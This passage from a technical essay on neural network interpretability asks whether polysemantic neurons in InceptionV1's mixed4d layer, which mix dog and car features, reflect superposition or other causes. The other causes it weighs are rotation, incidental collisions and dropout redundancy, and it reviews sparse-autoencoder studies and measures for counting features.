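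In the three-neuron example, one could add a fourth neuron that fires at 1 for any dog feature and subtracts 1.2 from the car readout. Dog neurons would then no longer need to fire separately, because even two or three dog features together would not produce a false car reading. However, the network would also miss cars that appear with dogs. For a car next to a snout, the readout would be 0.98 − 1.2, which is below zero. This is a good tradeoff if such images are rare. InceptionV1 has many dog neurons that could supply the inhibition, but nobody has traced such a connection in the car circuit.

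### Comparison with InceptionV1

Elhage and colleagues find their results consistent with real networks. Both real networks and the absolute-value model contain polysemantic neurons, often in the same layer as pure ones. In InceptionV1, the share of polysemantic neurons also rises with depth. The researchers suggest this is because later layers detect more specific features, which are rarer and therefore sparser. For example, a floppy ear appears in fewer places than an edge does. In the toy models, features share neurons more as sparsity increases.

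This agreement is encouraging but loose. The paper gives no figures for the share of polysemantic neurons in each layer or for how sparse the features in InceptionV1 are. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without a shortage of neurons. The depth trend also doesn't explain the car example by itself. Cars are about as rare in mixed4d as in mixed4c, because both layers process the same images on the same grid. If the toy model applies, something else must have changed between the two layers, such as the importance of a separate car feature or the number of other features competing for neurons.

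The toy models also have to reconstruct every feature they receive, with each feature weighted by an importance the experimenters choose. InceptionV1 only has to classify photographs, and can discard whatever doesn't help. Elhage and colleagues expect superposition and the mixture of pure and polysemantic neurons to carry over to real networks, but are much less sure about the geometry, including the placement of anticorrelated features in opposite directions. They write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and list the importance and sparsity of features in real models among the things researchers still need to estimate.

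## Whether the example shows superposition

The car example could support either of two claims. The weaker claim is that some neurons in mixed4d are polysemantic, in that they respond to both dogs and cars. The stronger claim is that this happens because mixed4d represents more features than its 528 neurons could hold separately, so some features have to share neurons. The 2022 definition of superposition requires this shortage of neurons, but the Distill article's definition doesn't.

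Researchers noticed polysemantic neurons before they had superposition as an explanation. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the observation to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues on "multifaceted" neurons, which fire for many types of feature. Even if the dog neurons in mixed4d do fire for cars, which the article gives no activation statistics to confirm, a shortage of neurons is only one of several possible reasons.

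### Mixed neurons without a shortage

Shi and colleagues give a simple case in which neurons are polysemantic even though there are enough for each feature to have its own. Two neurons each represent one feature, and the feature directions are then rotated by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, and rotating them back fully recovers both features.

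This exact case can't occur in mixed4d. After the rotation, one feature would have to push a neuron below zero, which the ReLU prevents. Something close to it could occur, though. Suppose a dog activates two neurons at (1, 0.5) and a car activates them at (0.5, 1). The directions overlap heavily, but a later layer can still read each feature exactly:

$$\text{dog} = \frac{4a_1 - 2a_2}{3}, \qquad \text{car} = \frac{4a_2 - 2a_1}{3}$$

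The car reading is 0 for a dog alone and 1 for a car alone. The readings stay correct when both are present, without a threshold. This is superposition under Shi and colleagues' definition, which requires overlapping directions and accurate recovery. It isn't superposition under the definition that Elhage and colleagues adopted in 2022, because two features fit in two dimensions.

One reason to doubt that tilted directions explain mixed4d is that the ReLU gives training some incentive to line features up with single neurons, as in the toy models. The car feature did line up with one in mixed4c, so this explanation also has to account for why the network tilted it one layer later, with the same kind of ReLU. The shortage explanation has a similar gap, since nobody has shown that mixed4d is more crowded than mixed4c.

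Polysemantic neurons can also form by accident. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary research report, starts from the fact that a network's weights are random before training. Each feature therefore has some neuron that happens to correlate with it best. If training strengthens this lead until one neuron carries the whole feature, two unrelated features that start with the same leading neuron may both end up there. With $n$ features and $m$ neurons, any given pair has a $1/m$ chance of starting this way, so the expected number of colliding pairs is

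$$\binom{n}{2}\frac{1}{m} \approx \frac{n^2}{2m}$$

A layer with 100 features and 1,000 neurons would start with about five colliding pairs. Collisions become rare only when the number of neurons exceeds roughly the square of the number of features.

The researchers tested this in an autoencoder much like the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, but with enough neurons for every feature. They added a penalty on the total activation of the hidden neurons and trained the model on inputs with one active feature each. The penalty shrinks all nonzero weights at the same rate, while the benefit of representing a feature increases large weights more than small ones. Large weights grow and small ones vanish, so each feature ends up with a single neuron.

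When two features collide on a neuron and their weights have opposite signs, the ReLU on the output removes the interference, and the neuron can keep both features. If the signs match, interference drives at least one of the weights to zero. The signs are opposite half the time, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about $n^2/4m$, and the trained models followed this trend. *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a workshop paper by Lecomte et al. on the same idea, reports that noise in the neurons can also produce incidental polysemanticity.

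So a network can have polysemantic neurons even when they aren't necessary. But this mechanism fits the car example poorly, because it leaves each feature on one neuron, whereas the Distill article describes a car feature spread over several. It also relies on opposite signs, which the ReLU in mixed4d rules out. The researchers suggest that two features could instead share a neuron safely if they never occur in the same context, which would fit cars and dogs better. They also acknowledge that the penalty they used isn't common in practice.

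A commenter also pointed out that no two features ever appeared together in the training data, so sharing neurons had no downside for the model. The commenter predicted that polysemantic neurons would become much rarer, and perhaps disappear, if features sometimes appeared together. The researchers replied that most unrelated features seldom appear together, but agreed that this needed testing.

Redundancy would better explain why the car feature is spread across several neurons. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random neurons, and a feature stored in several neurons can survive the loss of one. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Marshall and Kirchner showing that dropout can make neurons polysemantic in this way. A car feature copied across several dog neurons would look much like the article's figure, whether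 or not mixed4d was short of neurons.

Another possible reason for mixing comes from neuroscience. Neurons in the brain often respond to combinations of task variables, a property neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. Shi and colleagues describe work by Rigotti and colleagues showing that this mixing can make it easier for a simple linear readout to classify the combinations. This seems an unlikely reason for mixing cars with dogs, because photographs seldom contain both.

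### What the pure neuron in mixed4c leaves open

The pure car neuron shows that the network can tell cars from dogs, but each of the remaining explanations could apply to a network that has already separated the two. For example, before training, the neurons in mixed4d have random connections to those in mixed4c, including the car neuron, 4c:447. Training weakens connections that cause errors, but it would do little to weaken one that adds a small car signal to a dog neuron and rarely causes an error. The network would then have a pure car neuron followed by mixed neurons, even though the mixing had no benefit.

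The pure neuron also doesn't exclude a useful relation between the two features. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, distinguish features that share dimensions because they seldom occur together from features that share because they are related, such as the days of the week. Cars and dogs look like the unrelated kind, but a layer can receive two features separately and still combine them because later layers need the combination. (Ivanov and colleagues call the sharing of unrelated features "incidental interference". They mean an efficient use of space, whereas in "incidental polysemanticity" the word means an accident.)

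### The argument from capacity

Defenders of the shortage explanation can reply that mixed4d almost certainly has too few neurons for each feature to have its own. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) states the usual premise that natural data generally contain more interpretable features than a network has neurons. Most of these features are absent from most images, and the toy models show that sharing neurons is useful under those conditions. If the network represents more features than it has neurons, some sharing is unavoidable, whatever its initial random weights.

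Shi and colleagues describe an experiment that gives this reply some support, in which Kong and colleagues split neurons into sparser sub-neurons while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. On symbolic logic tasks, the split networks were less polysemantic and more accurate, and accuracy improved most where neurons had been shared by many features. Similar changes also improved convolutional networks. If sharing were always a harmless leftover of training, we wouldn't expect reducing it to help. But a wider network may also perform better for other reasons.

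The capacity argument is weakest in going from features in the data to features in the layer, because InceptionV1 doesn't have to keep every feature in the data. Even its 1,000 categories don't imply 1,000 features in mixed4d, because many categories can be combinations of the same parts, such as fur, snouts and wheels.

The researchers who proposed incidental polysemanticity point out that a shortage of neurons and accidental collisions can also operate together. By their formula, a layer with 528 features and 528 neurons would start training with about 264 colliding pairs, even though it has no shortage. Shi and colleagues wrote in a September 2026 survey that the relative contributions of rotation, redundancy and limited capacity to polysemanticity in a trained model "have not been measured". A shortage is a reasonable working hypothesis for mixed4d, but the support for it comes mostly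 from toy models and other networks.

### Sparse autoencoders trained on InceptionV1

Later researchers have looked for features in InceptionV1 without assuming that each one has its own neuron. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

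Here $x$ is the list of activations at one position, $d_i$ is a learned direction, and $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that direction, which is zero for most $i$. If mixed4d stores cars in dog neurons, one learned direction might combine 4d:241, 4d:277, 4d:417 and others in proportions that occur only for cars.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the five layers of early vision. The autoencoders learned two to eight times as many directions as there were neurons. Gorton sampled ten positions from each ImageNet photograph, favouring strong activations because most positions show only background, and trained on 5 billion activation vectors. For mixed3b, the main experiments used only the 5×5 branch, which has 96 neurons, and learned 768 directions.

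That branch contains the well-studied curve detectors, which cover many orientations but leave gaps between them. Gorton tested the learned directions on synthetic curves of different orientations and radii. Some directions closely matched the known neurons, and others responded to curves in the gaps, where no single neuron did. So the layer carries information about those curves that researchers had missed by examining one neuron at a time.

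Gorton also used the autoencoders to split polysemantic neurons. Neuron 3b:359 responds to curves in two very different orientations, and the autoencoder split it mainly into three directions: one for each curve and one for both. Gorton suspected that the third was an error and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties on activity. As the penalty increased, the direction for both curves weakened and the two single-curve directions strengthened. This favours the interpretation that the neuron combines two separate features, but it also shows that the result depends on the penalty the researcher chooses. Gorton expects these examples to be representative but doesn't try to establish that systematically.

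Gorton also found, using autoencoders trained on all of mixed3b, that many features were spread across branches. Gorton had expected each feature to stay within one branch. Even the feature most concentrated in the 5×5 branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there. Preliminary results for mixed4e looked similar. Based on the branch widths in mixed4d, 4d:241 and 4d:277 are in the 3×3 branch and 4d:417 is in the 5×5 branch. An autoencoder trained on only one branch would therefore miss part of a car feature stored in all three neurons.

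Researchers have since extended this work to later layers. Bozoukov reports that Gorton found interpretable features behind polysemantic neurons in mixed5b, and a circuit connecting mixed5a to mixed5b. Bozoukov then trained autoencoders on mixed4a to mixed4e, using whole layers to avoid missing features that cross branches. Each autoencoder had 16 times as many directions as its layer has channels (8,448 for mixed4d) and could use 32 of them at a time. Bozoukov took the ten positions with the strongest activations in each photograph and trained each autoencoder on about a billion activation vectors.

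In the 5×5 branch of mixed4b, Bozoukov found features that often responded to animals in a particular pose or part of the picture. The animal features in the 5×5 branches of mixed4d and mixed4e were more often specific to a species. Features for animal parts in mixed4d typically had between 40% and 60% of their weight in the 5×5 branch, which has only 12% of the layer's neurons. Bozoukov also traced a circuit by removing the activation vector most related to a feature and finding which vector in the next layer changed most. The circuit ran from features for animals facing left and right in mixed4b, through an animal-face feature in mixed4c, to features for dog fur and dog legs in mixed4d.

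Bozoukov doesn't discuss a car feature, although the 8,448 directions for mixed4d may include one. No published study appears to recover a car direction in mixed4d, measure its weight on the three dog neurons, or alter it to see how the network's classifications change. The intervention by Rajaram and colleagues comes closest, but it didn't isolate the dog neurons.

Methods for splitting a neuron's inputs could also help. Hamblin and colleagues found that 13 of the 12,864 convolution kernels leading to one AlexNet neuron were enough to reproduce its responses closely. Researchers could trim InceptionV1 this way twice, once to preserve the response of 4d:417 to dogs and once to preserve its response to cars. Finding two different sets of connections would be good evidence that the neuron is polysemantic. It wouldn't show whether the cause was an accidental collision or a shortage of neurons,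 since either could produce this result.

The incidental-polysemanticity researchers propose splitting the neuron. They would duplicate it, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to the incoming weights and continue training, in the hope that each copy takes over one feature. This might remove the mixing, but it would be a poor test of the cause because it gives the layer an extra neuron. The features might then separate even if a shortage of neurons had forced them together.

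### Interpretable directions and the number of features

Recovering a clean car direction would show that cars can be read from the mixed neurons, but it wouldn't by itself prove superposition in the 2022 sense. Klindt and colleagues reasoned that if superposition occurs, networks should contain meaningful directions that don't line up with neurons, and they found directions in convolutional networks that were more meaningful than single neurons. But such directions can also exist without superposition. The layer with a dog at (1, 0.5) and a car at (0.5, 1) contains them, even though it has as many neurons as features.

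The number of directions an autoencoder learns also doesn't show how many features a layer has. Bozoukov's autoencoder for mixed4d has 8,448 directions because he chose to make the set 16 times as large as the layer. An autoencoder can also split one of the network's features into several directions. Shi and colleagues cite a more worrying result from Korznikov and colleagues, who found that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. They also cite a finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that the inputs that most strongly activate a random direction form a coherent pattern about as often as those for a trained neuron. An interpretable set of photographs is therefore weak evidence about how a network stores its features.

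The stronger claim requires a count of features. Shi and colleagues propose counting the overlapping features that a single decoder can recover to a stated accuracy, then dividing by the number of dimensions. A result above 1 would establish that a layer holds more readable features than it has dimensions. This is straightforward in a toy model, where the researcher chose the features, but in mixed4d someone would first have to identify them.

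Bereska and colleagues try to avoid this problem with a measure based on how a sparse autoencoder uses its directions. They add up the activation of each direction over many inputs and calculate its share $p_i$ of the total. They then compute

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons. They interpret $F$ as the number of neurons the layer would need to carry the same activity without interference, so a value of $\psi$ above 1 indicates superposition. They tested the measure on 100 toy models that stored up to 20 features in five neurons. Its values correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated directly from the toy models' weights.

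The measure can also distinguish superposition from polysemanticity. Dropout can make neurons more polysemantic by spreading copies of each feature across neurons, but Bereska and colleagues found that it reduced the effective number of features by up to half. They suggest that the redundant copies take up space that other features could have used. If redundancy is the main reason that cars share neurons with dogs, mixed4d could have many polysemantic neurons and still have a low $\psi$.

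However, $F$ depends on how evenly activity is spread across the features as well as on how many there are. Suppose an autoencoder perfectly recovers the four features stored in three neurons in the earlier example. If all four have equal shares of the activity, $F$ is 4 and $\psi$ is 1.33. If one has 70% and the others have 10% each, $F$ falls to about 2.6 and $\psi$ to 0.85, although the layer still stores four features in three neurons. Rare features add little to $F$, but they are the ones the toy models most readily put in superposition. A low $\psi$ for mixed4d would therefore not rule out a car feature stored in dog neurons.

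A high value would also need careful interpretation. When Bereska and colleagues used too weak a penalty on activity, the estimate kept rising as they enlarged the learned set, because the autoencoder split features into ever finer pieces. They recommend comparing networks measured with identical settings and generally advise against relying on the absolute number. Their experiments on image classifiers used small networks and ResNet-18, a later convolutional network, with datasets of small images. Even a reliable value above 1 for mixed4d would describe the whole layer, so cars and dogs could still share neurons for a reason other than superposition.
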